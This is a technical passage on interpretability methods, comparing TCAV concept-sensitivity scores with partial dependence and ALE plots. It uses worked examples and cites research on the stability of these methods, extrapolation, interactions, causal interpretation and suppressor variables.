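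Both points favour later layers, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a deeper layer as the usual choice. It adds that the best layer depends on the concept and the architecture, and that earlier layers represent some concepts better. Nicolson and colleagues found examples of this in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The linear classifiers for dark corners and dark borders in the photographs were less accurate in later layers, probably because these layers retain less information about position.

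The chosen layer can be too close to the output. If the network performs only linear operations after that layer, the gradient is the same for every image. Suppose the zebra logit in the worked example were 2·a1 − a2. The gradient would be (2, −1) for all five photographs, every sensitivity would be 2, and the score would be 1. A different CAV could give a score of 0, but no CAV could give a score between 0 and 1. Nicolson and colleagues therefore excluded the final convolutional layer from their analysis. They also recommend computing CAVs at several layers, since the scores for one concept and one class can indicate opposite effects at different layers.

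### Checking the CAV

A CAV gets its name from the label on a folder of pictures, so the name doesn't show that the direction corresponds to the concept. Researchers can check whether it does in several ways.

The most common check on a CAV is to measure the linear classifier's accuracy on examples held out from fitting. Accuracy on the examples used for fitting is almost worthless because, with 100 pictures and 100,352 dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two sets perfectly, even with random labels. Kim and colleagues used a held-out set a third of the size of the training set. If the held-out set contains equal numbers of concept and reference examples, guessing gives 50% accuracy. In their main experiments, Nicolson and colleagues considered only CAVs with at least 90% accuracy.

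High classifier accuracy means that the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use that information. Schnoor and colleagues use the classifier's accuracy to test whether the information is present, and the concept sensitivities to test whether the network uses it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) also distinguishes decodability from use. If the zebra logit in the worked example were a2, the first neuron would still separate striped photographs from random ones, perhaps perfectly, but a step along the CAV would leave the logit unchanged.

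Another check is to sort pictures by how closely their activations align with the CAV. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which one would expect on a CEO's suit or tie. They also sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", and the top three showed women wearing neckties. These results support the method, but they also show that a CAV reflects whatever the example pictures have in common, including clothing and gender. Sorting is therefore a good way to find biases in one's examples.

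Kim and colleagues also used activation maximisation, which starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to move the activation further along the CAV. The CAVs for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that they considered recognisable. Their judgement is weaker evidence than held-out accuracy because they already knew what they were looking for.

Nicolson and colleagues' work on the melanoma network shows why more than one check is necessary. They trained CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random skin photographs as reference examples, held-out accuracy was only 50–65%. It rose to 60–75% when they instead used photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. But among these new CAVs, those with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAV for regular vascular structures, for instance,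 resembled the one for irregular vascular structures more than any other. They suspected that this was because the two shared reference examples. They concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, although many of the scores agreed across layers and pointed in the medically expected direction.

For image classifiers, one can also arrange the CAV's entries back into the grid of positions they came from to see where the large ones are. The CAV for dark borders in the melanoma network gave most weight to the top of the picture. When Nicolson and colleagues retrained this CAV on randomly flipped pictures, its accuracy improved, but much of the imbalance remained. This suggests that the network itself represents dark borders unevenly.

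### Access and cost

TCAV needs access to the network's internals to get the activations of the concept and reference examples and the gradients of the logit for the class images. Someone who could change the activations and run the rest of the network could estimate each sensitivity without gradients, by taking a small step along the CAV and measuring the change in the logit. Access to the training data is less important. Reference examples often come from the training set, but an auditor with a copy of the model can use other pictures of the same kind, although a different choice may change the CAV.

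The model also has to respond smoothly to small changes. Li notes that TCAV should in theory work for any model with a directional derivative, which is the rate of change along a direction. This excludes decision trees, because their predictions stay constant between thresholds and then jump, making the rate of change zero almost everywhere. Partial dependence plots don't have this restriction. TCAV doesn't strictly need a class logit, though. Wenkmann and Garreau applied it to CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, by replacing the logit with the similarity between each zebra picture and the words "a photo of a zebra".

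An image's gradient does not depend on the CAV, so the analyst can compute it once for a given class and layer and reuse it for every concept and every run. With 1,000 zebra photographs and 500 runs, the analyst computes 1,000 gradients, fits 500 classifiers and multiplies a gradient by a CAV 500,000 times. This takes little time on a modern computer, probably less than collecting good examples of the concept.

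## What mathematics shows about partial dependence plots

A few lines of algebra prove that a PDP has exactly the desired shape for some models, and show how much it can hide or distort for others, even with unlimited data. Estimating the PDP from a finite number of rows adds further error.

### Models for which the curve is right

The simplest favourable case is an additive model, in which every feature has its own term:

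f = g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gp(xp)

When a model is the sum of g1(x1) and terms that do not involve x1, setting x1 to the same value in every row makes g1(x1) the same in every row. The other terms average to a number that does not depend on x1. The PDP of x1 is therefore g1(x1) plus a constant, so it has the right shape however complicated g1 is. Apley and Zhu (2016) call this property additive recovery in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. It does not require the features to be independent. For example, if the model is 3·x1 + x2², the PDP of x1 is a line with a slope of 3, even if x1 and x2 are nearly equal in every row.

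A similar result holds for a model that multiplies a function of x1 by a function of the other features, f = g(x1)·h(x2, …, xp). The PDP of x1 is then g(x1) times the average of h, even if the features are correlated. Multiplying by this average can flip or flatten the curve. If h is +1 for 40% of the rows and −1 for the rest, its average is −0.2, and the PDP shows g upside down at a fifth of its height. If the two values are equally common, the average is zero and the PDP is flat.

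Most trained models are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative, and their features are usually correlated.

### One model, three curves

Consider the model

f = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2

and suppose that both features follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.9. There are at least three reasonable ways to draw a curve for x1.

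The PDP averages over the x2 values from all the rows, whatever the value of x1. The average of x2 is 0 and the average of x2² is 1, so the PDP is x1 + 0.5.

The conditional mean is the average prediction for the rows that really have a given value of x1. In those rows, x2 averages 0.9·x1 and x2² averages 0.81·x1² + 0.19, so the conditional mean is x1 + 1.305·x1² + 0.095. Apley and Zhu call a plot of this curve an M plot. Friedman rejected this alternative when he introduced PDPs.

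The accumulated local effects (ALE) curve averages slopes instead of predictions. With x2 held fixed, the prediction changes with x1 at a rate of 1 + x2. Among the rows near a given x1, this rate averages 1 + 0.9·x1. Adding up these average rates from left to right gives x1 + 0.45·x1² plus a constant.

| Curve | Formula | Change from x1 = 0 to 2 | Change from x1 = 0 to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | x1 + 0.5 | +2 | −2 |
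| Conditional mean | x1 + 1.305·x1² + 0.095 | +7.22 | +3.22 |
| ALE | x1 + 0.45·x1² + constant | +3.8 | −0.2 |

The curves differ even on whether the prediction rises or falls as x1 goes from 0 to −2, but none of them contains a mistake. The PDP shows what the average prediction would be if x1 had a given value in every row and nothing else changed. The conditional mean is the average prediction for rows that actually have that value, so it suits someone who wants to know which customers a model rates highly. The ALE curve shows how the predictions for existing rows respond to small changes in x1, with these responses added up along the curve.

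Liu and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the conditional mean is the ALE curve plus a "cross effect" for each other feature. The cross effect combines the model's response to that feature with the rate at which the feature tends to rise with x1. In the example, the cross effect is 0.855·x1², and adding it to the ALE curve's 0.45·x1² gives the coefficient of 1.305 in the table. Cross effects make the conditional mean a misleading description of how the model uses x1. If the features are independent, the cross effects vanish and all three curves have the same shape.

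### Extrapolation

The PDP's simple formula averages predictions over combinations of features that hardly ever occur. Among rows with x1 = 2, x2 has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of only 0.44, so x2 = −1 is more than six standard deviations below the mean. The PDP at x1 = 2 nevertheless gives x2 = −1 the same weight as it has in the whole population. About 16% of all rows have an x2 of −1 or less, but among rows with x1 = 2 the share would be less than one in ten billion. Only 17% of the predictions that the PDP averages at x1 = 2 have an x2 within two standard deviations of the mean for rows with x1 = 2.

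This does no harm in the example, because the formula for f holds everywhere, but a trained model may not follow one formula everywhere. Suppose a second model matches f except that it adds 10 whenever x1 and x2 differ by more than 2. This affects about eight rows in a million, so no ordinary accuracy test would distinguish the two models. At x1 = 2, half of the combinations in the PDP fall in the affected region, so the second model's PDP is 7.5 there, compared with 2.5 for the first. Both curves are faithful, because the models do behave differently on those combinations. But a reader who takes the second curve to describe the model's behavior on real cases will be badly wrong.

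Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, separates two complaints that people often conflate. One is that some combinations of feature values are impossible or absurd, such as a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kg. The other, which Grömping considers more important, is that a flexible model can give poor predictions even for sensible combinations if none like them occurred in training. A linear model extrapolates well to such combinations if its assumed structure is right, but random forests and neural networks assume much less structure.

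The same paper shows that we may learn little about this from the training data. Grömping simulated 2,000 rows of two features with a correlation of −0.9 and trained two random forests that differed in a single setting. Each explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data. On a grid that covered the whole range of both features, including the corners without data, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133. A linear model of the correct form had an error of 0.04. The difference between the forests affects their PDPs but could not be seen from their fit to the training data.

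Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend checking for dependence between features before drawing any plot. The usual correlation coefficient can miss dependence because it measures only linear relationships. For example, if x1 is symmetric around zero and x2 is its square, their correlation is zero even though x1 determines x2. The paper adds that extrapolation is the right choice for an analyst who wants to know how the model responds to inputs unlike the data.

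### How ALE plots avoid it, and what they give up

Apley and Zhu designed ALE plots so that each row moves only a short distance from its real position. The analyst divides the range of the feature into K intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each. For every row, the model makes one prediction with the feature at the upper end of the row's own interval and one with the feature at the lower end. The average difference between the two, over the rows in an interval, is the local effect. The curve is the running total of the local effects:

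ALE(x) = Σ over intervals k up to x of (1/n_k) × Σ over rows i in interval k of [f(z_k, x_C of row i) − f(z_{k−1}, x_C of row i)] − constant

Here z_{k−1} and z_k are the ends of interval k, n_k is the number of rows in it, and x_C stands for the other features. The constant makes the curve average zero over the data.

ALE differs from the conditional mean because it averages differences between predictions rather than the predictions themselves. In the example above, a row with x1 = 1.95 and x2 = 1.7 falls in the interval from 1.9 to 2.0. Its prediction is 6.845 with x1 set to 2.0 and 6.575 with x1 set to 1.9. Both predictions include 1.445 from the term x2²/2, which cancels in the difference of 0.27. The conditional mean keeps this term and attributes its trend to x1. Because of the cancellation, ALE has additive recovery, as the PDP does.

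ALE plots also take less computation than PDPs. They use two predictions per row for one feature and four for a pair, regardless of the number of intervals. With 50 grid points per feature, a PDP takes 25 times as many predictions for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

Apley and Zhu compared the two plots on a neural network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather and from calendar features such as the hour and the month. The ALE curve for "feeling temperature" rose to about 26°C and then fell, while the PDP kept rising beyond 40°C. They preferred the ALE curve because it agreed with common sense, and it probably is a better guide to how rentals depend on the weather. The PDP may still describe the network accurately. Feeling temperature is strongly correlated with air temperature and with the month, so the PDP includes predictions for unrealistic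 cases, such as winter hours with a feeling temperature of 40°C. The network may well predict many rentals for those hours.

Each stretch of an ALE curve describes different rows, so the curve does not show how the prediction for a single row would change if its feature moved across the whole range. Apley and Zhu warn against reading it that way even for additive models, because moving one feature that far would take the row outside the data. ALE also needs an order for the categories of a categorical feature, because it compares neighbouring values.

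Grömping's main objection concerns interactions. Take the model

f = 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2

in which x1 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and x2 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. For any fixed x1, the prediction is a straight line in x2. The PDP of x2 is also a straight line, 210 + 0.5·x2, whatever the correlation between the features. With a correlation of −0.9, though, the ALE curve is 2.3·x2 − 0.018·x2² plus a constant. Its slope falls from 0.86 at x2 = 40 to 0.14 at x2 = 60. With a correlation of +0.9 the curve bends the other way. The bend comes from the data, because rows with a high x2 tend to have a low x1 in one case and a high x1 in the other. Grömping argues that ALE repeats the error of the conditional mean, only with slopes in place of predictions, and calls ALE plots defective for this reason.

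Apley and Zhu had anticipated the point. For f = x1·x2 with standard normal features and correlation ρ, the PDP of x1 is zero and the ALE curve is ρ·(x1² − 1)/2. If ρ is large and positive, raising x1 tends to increase the prediction for rows where x1 is positive and decrease it where x1 is negative. Only the ALE curve shows this. Apley and Zhu doubt that separate curves mean much in such a case, and consider the dispute "largely academic" because nobody should interpret the curves without also looking at the interaction.

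Both sides have a point, but Grömping's argument proves less than it seems to, because the PDP's slope of 0.5 also depends on the data, through the mean of x1. When features interact, any single curve depends on both the model and the data. ALE uses the typical x1 of rows near each x2, while the PDP uses the typical x1 of all the rows. ALE seems better for describing how a flexible model behaves on realistic inputs, and the PDP is better for a model that one trusts to extrapolate. Molnar's textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* calls ALE plots an "unbiased" alternative to PDPs, which is too generous without a qualification. ALE recovers additive models under any correlation, but it recovers multiplicative models only if its feature is independent of the others, a condition that the PDP does not need.

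### Interactions that cancel

A PDP can mislead even when features are independent. Suppose f = x1·x2, where x2 is +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half, independently of x1. The average of x2 is zero, so the PDP of x1 is a flat line at zero, although each ICE curve has a slope of +1 or −1. An auditor who saw only the PDP might conclude that the model ignores x1, when x1 determines the absolute value of every prediction. An ALE plot would also be flat, because it has the same shape as the PDP when features are independent.

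ICE curves are the most direct remedy, since half of them would rise and half would fall. They show that x1 interacts with another feature, but not which one. This is obvious when there are only two features, but with 50 the analyst could colour the curves by each of the other features in turn, or draw many two-feature plots.

A number that ranks the pairs would save much of this work. Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed one, now known as the H-statistic, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It relies on the fact that, if two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones, once all three functions are shifted to average zero. The statistic measures how far this fails:

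H² = Σ [PD12(row i) − PD1(row i) − PD2(row i)]² / Σ PD12(row i)²

Both sums run over the rows of the data. A value of 0 means that the effects of the two features simply add up, and a value of 1 means that their joint effect consists entirely of interaction.

In the example, PD12 is x1·x2 and PD1 is zero. If x1 has a mean of zero, PD2 is also zero and H² is 1, so the statistic detects an interaction that the PDP does not show at all. But H² also depends on the data. If x1 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, PD2 becomes 2·x2 and H² drops to 0.2, although the model and its ICE slopes are unchanged. A low value can therefore mean that the other effects are large rather than that the interaction is weak. Because the statistic is computed from partial dependence functions, it also has their extrapolation problem.

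Real models are rarely perfectly additive, so H² will usually be a little above zero even when the data contain no interaction. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes how Friedman and Popescu judge whether a value is large enough to matter. They generate artificial data sets without interactions, train a new model on each and compute the statistic again. The results show how large a value the same training procedure can produce by chance, so the test depends on that procedure as well as on the original model. Retraining takes a lot of computation for large models.

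The H-statistic gives the strength of an interaction but not its form. Regional plots show the form by dividing the rows into groups and drawing a separate PDP for each. *REPID* (2022) introduces a method of this kind and illustrates it with data from the formula

y = 0.2·x1 − 8·x2 + 8·x2·[x1 > 0] + 16·x2·[x3 = 0] + noise

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds for half of the rows. The slope for x2 is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on x1 and x3, and a model that had learned the formula exactly would have a PDP with the average slope of 4. No row has that slope. Splitting the rows by x3 gives two regional curves with slopes of 12 and −4, and accounts for 80% of the variance in the slopes. Splitting them by the sign of x1 accounts for only 20%. REPID looks for splits that make the shapes of the ICE curves within each group as similar as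 possible, so it should choose x3 first. A second split, by the sign of x1, would recover all four slopes. GADGET, a later extension of the method, searches for groups that suit several features at once and can also use ALE curves.

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) works in the opposite order, first clustering ICE curves with similar shapes and then looking for a short rule that describes the rows in each cluster. For a model of bicycle rentals, the result might be that warmth increases predicted rentals at weekends but matters less on weekdays. Britton also tested how well one could reproduce a model's predictions from a plot alone, and VINE did better than ordinary PDPs on several data sets. A plot with more curves should do better, but the result confirms that the single average left out information about the model.

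Regional plots can reduce extrapolation too. Grömping's stratified PDP groups the rows by a feature that is strongly correlated with the plotted one, and draws each group's curve only over the plotted feature's values in that group. In data on 392 cars, engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90. A random forest's predicted fuel economy fell steeply with displacement among the cars with the least horsepower, but hardly changed among those with the most. With any such method, the explanation becomes less global with every split, and groups of one row each would produce the full set of ICE curves.

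### When a PDP shows cause and effect

People who look at a PDP often want to know what would happen to the real outcome if someone changed the feature. Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out in 2021 that, under certain conditions, the curve answers that question too. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, sets the two formulas side by side. The PDP is the average of f(x1, X_C) over the other features X_C. The back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for estimating causal effects from observational data, is

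E[Y(x1)] = average over X_C of E[Y | X1 = x1, X_C]

Here Y(x1) is the outcome that would occur if an intervention set the feature to x1, and the right-hand side averages the expected outcome for given feature values. If the model predicts this expected outcome accurately, this average is the PDP.

For the curve to show a causal effect, several conditions must hold:

- The other features must account for all confounding, so that among rows with the same X_C, the value of x1 is unrelated to the outcomes that would occur under each possible intervention. Pearl's back-door criterion gives a way to check this on a diagram of causes. It requires the other features to block every non-causal path between x1 and the outcome that starts with an arrow into x1, and to include no consequences of x1.
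- The outcome under an intervention must be the same as the outcome when x1 takes that value naturally, and one person's x1 must not affect another person's outcome.
- Every value of x1 must be possible for every combination of the other features. This is the extrapolation problem again. Where it fails, the data contain no information about the effect, and the curve depends on the model's guesses.

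The rule against including consequences of x1 is easy to break, because analysts usually give a model every feature that improves its accuracy. Suppose each weekly hour of exercise lowers blood pressure by 1 point directly and also reduces body weight by 2 kg, and each kilogram of weight adds half a point. The total effect of an extra hour is then a drop of 2 points. But if a perfect model uses both exercise and weight, its PDP for exercise has a slope of only −1, because the method changes exercise while keeping everyone's weight the same. Removing weight would make the model less accurate, but its PDP would then show the correct total effect, provided that nothing else confounds the relationship.

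None of this affects the causal reading of the PDP as a description of the model itself. There the "outcome" is the prediction, which depends only on the features, so there is no unmeasured confounding. Even so, the result can depend on what counts as changing a feature. Zhao gives the example of a television weatherman who always repeats a weather model's forecast. A formula that uses the weatherman's words fits the data as well as one that uses the weather model's output, so neither a PDP nor an ALE plot can separate the weatherman's contribution to the forecast from the weather model's.

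Zhao also interprets the ALE curve causally. For a yes-or-no feature, it corresponds to the natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing the feature while the others keep the values they would have had without the change. This interpretation requires the further assumption that nothing confounds the feature with the others, which Zhao notes may be false even when the aim is only to explain a model.

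### Suppressor variables

The last result concerns suppressor variables, which are features that help a model predict an outcome although they are unrelated to it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a case that can be pictured as a blood test. Let z be +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. The test reading is x1 = z + η, where η is the machine's error. A second feature, x2 = η, records only that error. It has no association with illness, so a model that used only x2 could do no better than guessing.

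The model f = x1 − x2 subtracts the error and recovers z perfectly. If η follows a standard normal distribution, using x2 as well as x1 raises the best possible accuracy from 84% to 100%.

The average of x1 is zero, so the PDP of x2 is −x2, which slopes down as steeply as the PDP of x1 slopes up. The conditional mean for x2 is flat, because patients with a high machine error are as likely to be ill as anyone else. Wilming and colleagues prove the same contrast for a more general case, in which both features contain correlated noise and neither reveals the error exactly. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives PDP slopes of 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. Ranking the features by the steepness of their PDPs would put the suppressor first, even though its conditional mean is flat.

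Wilming and colleagues regard this as a failure of the PDP as an explanation. They argue that people who hear that a feature is important assume it is associated with the outcome, and they propose requiring this association for importance. A doctor who saw the downward curve might wrongly conclude that a high x2 is a sign of health and start looking for a biological reason. A causal interpretation of the curve would also be wrong. The machine's error is one of the causes of the test reading, so a model that includes the reading violates the back-door criterion for x2.

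The opposite view is that the curve is faithful. The model does lower its prediction when x2 rises and x1 stays the same, and it is right to do so, because a larger error means that less of the reading is due to illness. Molnar and colleagues describe methods that change one feature independently of the others as "true to the model" but not to the data. They add that the conditional mean is true to the data but not to the model. For example, if the model is f = x1 and the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional mean given x2 is 0.9·x2, although the model never uses x2. The PDP of x2 is flat, which is the right result for an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature.

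The proposed requirement also handles interactions between features poorly, and Wilming and colleagues leave interactions for future work. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, so neither could count as important under this requirement, even though together they determine the outcome.

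The PDP of a suppressor correctly describes the model, and hiding the slope would conceal something the model relies on. The mistake is to read the slope as a fact about patients. Drawing the conditional mean next to the PDP is an easy safeguard. A steep PDP beside a flat conditional mean suggests that the model may be using the feature to correct another one.

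## What mathematics shows about TCAV scores

A TCAV score uses only the sign of each image's concept sensitivity, so it doesn't show how much a step towards the concept raises the logit. It also doesn't show what a larger step would do or whether the images contain the concept. The score depends on a CAV that the analyst estimates from a limited number of examples. The score can vary between runs even when the CAV barely changes, and the CAV can point away from the concept no matter how many examples the analyst uses.

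### What the sign of a derivative leaves out

Suppose a neuron's activation a1 is 0 for photographs without stripes and 3 for photographs of zebras. The zebra logit is 5·a1 up to a1 = 2 and stays at 10 beyond that, so removing the stripes from a zebra photograph would lower the logit from 10 to 0. But a small step towards "striped" from a1 = 3 doesn't change the logit, so every concept sensitivity is zero and the TCAV score is 0. If the logit instead rose at a rate of 0.01 beyond a1 = 2, the score would be 1, and if it fell at that rate, the score would be 0. In both cases, removing the stripes would still lower the logit by about 10.

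Real networks may well behave like this, because extra stripes add little evidence when an image already has plenty. Comparing the logit at a1 = 3 with the logit at a1 = 0 would show the full effect. Integrated gradients does something similar by adding up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Wenkmann and Garreau mention Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that uses this technique. However, a long step can lead to activations that no real image produces, which is the same extrapolation problem that partial dependence plots have. TCAV's tiny step avoids this problem, but it only describes how the network behaves very close to each image's activations.

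A high score also doesn't mean that the images contain the concept. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) computed scores for ladybirds in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They found that "striped" mattered more than "zigzagged", especially in later layers, and suggested that this was because many of the photographs show blades of grass. They may be right, but the score could be high without any stripes in the photographs. If the ladybird logit were 2·a1 − a2, a step towards stripes would raise it for every photograph, with or without grass.

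### How much the score varies between runs

Different random photographs give different CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau analysed how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of reference examples, N, grows while the concept examples stay the same. They measured a CAV's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries.

The simplest case is a CAV computed as the average concept activation minus the average reference activation. The concept average is fixed, so all the variation comes from the reference average:

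variance of the CAV = (variance of one reference activation) / N

This holds for any N. For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove a similar result in the limit of large N, where the CAV follows a bell curve around a fixed vector and its variance falls as 1/N. The proof assumes that:

- the reference activations surround the average concept activation, with at least some minimum share of them lying a certain distance out in every direction;
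- the classifier's constant term adjusts at a steady rate as the reference examples come to outnumber the concept examples;
- the CAV converges to a fixed vector;
- extremely large activations are rare, which is true of any network whose activations have an upper limit.

The theorem assumes that the CAV converges, which is part of what an analyst would like to know, so it is mainly about the speed of convergence. It also concerns a limit in which the reference examples far outnumber the layer's dimensions. In practice there may be 100 examples and 100,000 dimensions, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee much about ordinary use.

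A concept sensitivity is the gradient multiplied by the CAV, so its variance falls as 1/N too. But the TCAV score uses only its sign. Suppose that an image's estimated sensitivity follows a bell curve around its true value, meaning the value that unlimited reference examples would give, with a standard deviation of 1/√N. The chance of a positive estimate is then:

| True sensitivity | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
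|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 84% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Directional derivatives near zero therefore keep changing sign from run to run. These changes may not average out over the class, because all the images share one CAV and their derivatives may change sign together. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance of the TCAV score can stay constant even as the variance of the CAV approaches zero.

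They argue this informally, and the table suggests that the claim needs qualifying. An image stays undecided however large N gets only if its true sensitivity is exactly zero. If the sensitivities in a class are spread smoothly across zero, the share of undecided images shrinks as N grows, and the variance of the score should eventually fall. The variance plateaus permanently only if a whole group of images has zero sensitivity. This happens, for example, when the network is linear after the chosen layer and the concept has no effect on the logit, so the score jumps between 0 and 1.

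### Tests on four kinds of data

Wenkmann and Garreau tested their results on models for images, census data, film reviews, and images combined with text. They varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the experiment ten times. They report that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N for all four kinds of data, while the variance of the score stays roughly constant in most settings.

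The curves they fitted to the results, which have the form a/N + b, give a more mixed picture. If b were zero, going from 10 to 300 reference examples would divide the variance by 30. For one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the fitted curves give these values:

| How the CAV is computed | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Score variance, N = 10 | Score variance, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
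| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.0048 | 0.0031 |
| Difference of averages | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 |

The variance of the CAV falls by only about a third with the support vector machine, the original code's default. One possible reason is that the software fits this classifier with a partly random procedure, so some variation would remain even if the examples never changed. The variance of the score falls about tenfold with the difference of averages, so it doesn't always plateau.

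In other settings the scores are much less stable. For the network that predicts income from census data, the fitted variance of the score for "female" at one layer is 0.073 even with 300 reference examples and a support vector machine. The standard deviation is therefore 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one run could easily give 0.4 and the next 0.8, which would support opposite conclusions.

Wenkmann and Garreau also varied several details on the census data. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights in the classifier, made the CAVs more stable. The layer and the scaling of the activations also affected how much the CAVs varied, but the random starting point for fitting the classifier hardly mattered. Using more concept examples generally made the CAVs more stable, though Wenkmann and Garreau caution that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

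They advise analysts who want a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from a network, to use the difference of averages and put as many reference examples as possible into one run. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the same examples among many runs of modest size and averaging the scores. If the runs are independent and each score has the same variance, averaging s scores divides the variance by s.

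### α-TCAV

Schnoor and colleagues locate the problem in the abrupt jump from "not positive" to "positive" at zero. Their α-TCAV replaces it with a smooth curve:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α·S) over the images of the class

Here S is the concept sensitivity and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An image with zero sensitivity contributes Φ(0) = 0.5, one with a large positive sensitivity contributes nearly 1, and one with a large negative sensitivity contributes nearly 0. A concept that has no effect on any image therefore scores 0.5, rather than the ambiguous 0 it gets from the ordinary score.

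The number α sets the steepness of the curve. The five zebra photographs in the earlier example had sensitivities of 1, 2, −0.5, 0.5 and 3, and an ordinary score of 0.8. With α = 0.1 the score is 0.55, because a very flat curve moves every contribution towards 0.5. With α = 1 it is 0.76, and with α = 10 it is 0.8 again. As α increases, the score approaches the ordinary one and becomes just as unstable near zero.

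One choice of α gives the score a clear meaning. Let τ be the standard deviation of an image's estimated sensitivity S across repeated samples of examples. If the estimates follow a normal distribution and all true sensitivities were equally plausible beforehand, then Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. For S = 0.5, this probability is 0.84 when τ = 0.5 and almost 1 when τ = 0.1. Averaging the probabilities over a class gives the expected share of its images with a positive true sensitivity.

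Since τ differs between images, α must differ too. τ is easy to compute when the CAV is a difference of averages. The analyst takes the dot product of an image's gradient with each example's activation, finds the variance of the results separately for the concept and reference examples, divides each variance by the number of examples in its set, and adds the two to get τ². This measures only sampling uncertainty, so a precise estimate along a badly chosen direction would still give a probability near 0 or 1.

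### Should one split the sample?

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to divide a fixed sample among many runs. Dividing the sample gives each run fewer examples and therefore a noisier CAV, which pushes the expected score towards 0.5. Averaging the scores across runs makes the result more repeatable but doesn't remove this bias.

The table below shows the expected score for a single image, calculated from their formulas, with its standard deviation in brackets. "Signal" is the true sensitivity divided by the standard deviation it would have if all the examples went into one CAV.

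| Method | Signal = 0 | Signal = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, ordinary score | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.98 (0.15) |
| 25 smaller runs, averaged | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.66 (0.10) |
| One CAV, α chosen to match 25 runs | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.07) |
| One CAV, α chosen to give a probability | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.92 (0.13) |

Splitting the sample works very well for an image with no true sensitivity. For an image with a signal of 2, it gives a stable score of about 0.66, although a single CAV would detect the image's positive sensitivity 98% of the time.

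The third row sets α to 1/(τ·√(s − 1)), where s is the number of runs being imitated. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the resulting smooth score equals the expected average of s runs, given the CAV from the full sample. The real average has the same mean but extra noise, so its variance can't be lower than the smooth score's. For an image with no true sensitivity, the smooth score reduces the variance by about a third. The proof holds for whole classes as well as single images, but it assumes that the CAVs follow a bell curve and that their covariance is known, whereas in practice the analyst has to estimate it.

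The two papers also differ in what they treat as random. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed and use all of them in every run, as Kim and colleagues did. Schnoor and colleagues treat both the concept and the reference examples as random samples and divide both among the runs, which makes splitting look more harmful. But their approach also exposes an error that repeated runs with the same concept examples cannot reveal. They show that, for a difference of averages, even unlimited reference examples leave a variance equal to that of one concept activation divided by the number of concept examples. Two analysts with different pictures of stripes could therefore get different scores, even if each analyst's score is stable across runs.

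Not splitting a limited sample seems better for getting the sign right. Splitting helps if the aim is only a repeatable score, but the smooth score does at least as well under the model's assumptions. The dispute matters less when reference examples are plentiful, because the analyst can do many large runs.

Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on bird photographs with ten attributes, ten bird classes and samples of 40, 160 or 400 examples. They trained a new non-linear classifier on an image network's fixed representations, using three random seeds. For each setting they drew 250 samples and compared the smooth scores with the average of five runs. The version designed to imitate repeated runs closely matched their mean and had the lowest variance, while the ordinary score from one CAV had the highest. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing adds little for an analyst who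 only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most.

The result also depended on which direction was used as the reference. An attribute is more common in some species than in others, so a CAV trained on all the photographs may partly represent species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore made a second, balanced reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. The probability version did best against the pooled direction from all the photographs, but the more cautious version was generally better against the balanced one. For some of the smooth scores, the error against the balanced direction grew slightly with the sample size. As the random error shrank, the systematic difference between the two directions became more visible.

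### When the CAV points away from the concept

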